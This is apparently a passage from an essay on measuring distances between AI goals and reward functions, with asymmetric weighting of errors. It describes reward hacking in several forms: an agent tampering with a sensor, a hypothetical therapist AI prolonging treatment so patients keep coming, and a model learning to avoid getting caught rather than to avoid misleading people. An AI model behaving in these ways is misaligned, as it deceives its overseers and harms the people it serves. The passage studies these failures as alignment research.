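Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, can have this effect if the large reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-situation example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding situations and can often return to promising but unrewarding ones. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had to climb a ladder on its way to a key learned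 a reward for getting to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist their compulsions for a minute and never builds up to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming.

Confusion between means and ends arises naturally when systems learn from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard methods assume that the choice reflects the reward in the behavior being compared, not what it leads to later. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose with the future in mind, and the comparisons are between single steps, these methods learn to treat the means completely as ends. Potential shaping also rewards progress, but without the danger of turning means into ends.

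So harm need not rise with distance. A distance can at best bound the harm, and only if it accounts for which outcomes a system can reach and which it would choose.

### Should the distance carry the difference in harm?

Someone could accept the first three premises and still want a neutral distance, so that people first measure how the goals differ and then weigh the harms when they decide what to do. The results on weighting after training support this approach. So does the work of Hasan and Biswas, who report needless refusals and unsafe answers separately and conclude that neither the cautious nor the permissive strategy is better everywhere.

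Keeping the errors separate also preserves information. Suppose a distance adds 3 for each unit of overvaluation and 1 for each unit of undervaluation. A total of 6 could mean an overvaluation of 2 or an undervaluation of 6. Someone who later decides that the two errors are equally bad can't recover the equally weighted total from this number.

But this is an argument for reporting two numbers, not for a symmetric distance. A distance that gives each unit a weight of 1 in both directions is still weighted, and it obscures the direction just as much.

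A further objection is that no distance is neutral, because every way of standardizing goals involves a choice about what counts. EPIC ignores scale and shaping, DARD is designed to ignore impossible steps, and the STARC metrics differ in the norm they use. The clearest case is the coverage distribution. With equal weight on well-stocked, overfull and empty weeks, the assistant that scores them at 10, 12 and 1 is at an EPIC distance of 0.43 from the office's goal. If overfull weeks get only 1% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the distance falls to 0.09, although the assistant still overfills the storeroom every week. Whoever chose the second set of weights has decided, perhaps without noticing, that errors about overfull weeks hardly matter.

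This objection is right about the existing distances, but it doesn't justify an asymmetric one. Ignoring scale and shaping makes sense whatever a user's priorities are, because they never change how a goal ranks policies. The relative badness of a needless refusal and an unsafe answer does depend on those priorities. A children's helpline and a chemistry department could agree on everything about how a model behaves and still disagree about that ratio. If no distance is neutral, the choices behind a distance should be stated openly, but that is no reason to add another choice that different users would make differently.

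The fourth premise is most convincing when nobody will make a separate decision after the measurement. If a company releases any model whose distance from the intended goal is below 0.1, or trains a model directly to reduce the distance, then the distance determines the decision. Symmetric weights would then treat the two errors as equally harmful, even if nobody believes they are. But the weights should come from the task in question, and they will be wrong for other tasks.

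### Which goal to measure from

All four premises assume that designers measure the learned goal's distance from the intended goal. In practice, designers often measure its distance from the training reward, because the reward is what they have written down. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, explains why getting closer to the training reward can mean getting further from the intended goal.

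Byrnes considers a hypothetical future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. One process teaches it how the world works, and another adjusts its desires to match a reward function. The reward function will have flaws, and the closer the match, the more the AI wants to exploit them. For example, if the reward includes people's approval, the AI may come to want to force people to approve. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. If the designers stop adjusting the desires early, the AI may keep desires that were never quite right, which is under-sculpting. On this view, reward hacking comes from updating the desires too much and goal misgeneralization from updating them too little.

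For the office, suppose the training reward comes from a sensor in the storeroom, and taping over the sensor makes it report perfect stock:

| | Well stocked | Overfull | Empty | Sensor taped over | Largest error against training reward | Largest error against intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Training reward | 10 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Learned goal, early | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
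| Learned goal, late | 10 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Between the early and late stages, the largest error against the training reward falls from 12 to 1, while the largest error against the intended goal rises from 2 to 11. The assistant goes from keeping the storeroom well stocked to taping over the sensor. Making the distance asymmetric wouldn't help if it is still measured from the training reward, because by that measure the late assistant overvalues nothing.

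Byrnes doubts that stopping training at the right moment, as the table might suggest, would work. This approach assumes that a system learns what the designers meant before it learns the loopholes. But "don't get caught misleading people" may be no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and a system may learn the first rule sooner, because people react only when they notice they have been misled. In that case, training moves toward the wrong goal from the start. Byrnes thinks blocking some updates and allowing others is more promising. For instance, people seem to learn compassion from those around them without unlearning it when they are alone.

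Stopping the updates creates another problem. A system whose desires are fixed on something like "human flourishing" will eventually have to apply that idea to situations nobody had in mind, and Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. A reader of the post disagrees, pointing out that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up from human culture. Either way, the designers' own idea of flourishing may not yet cover such situations. If the intended goal assigns no score to a situation, there is nothing to subtract the learned score from, so neither a symmetric nor an asymmetric distance is defined there.
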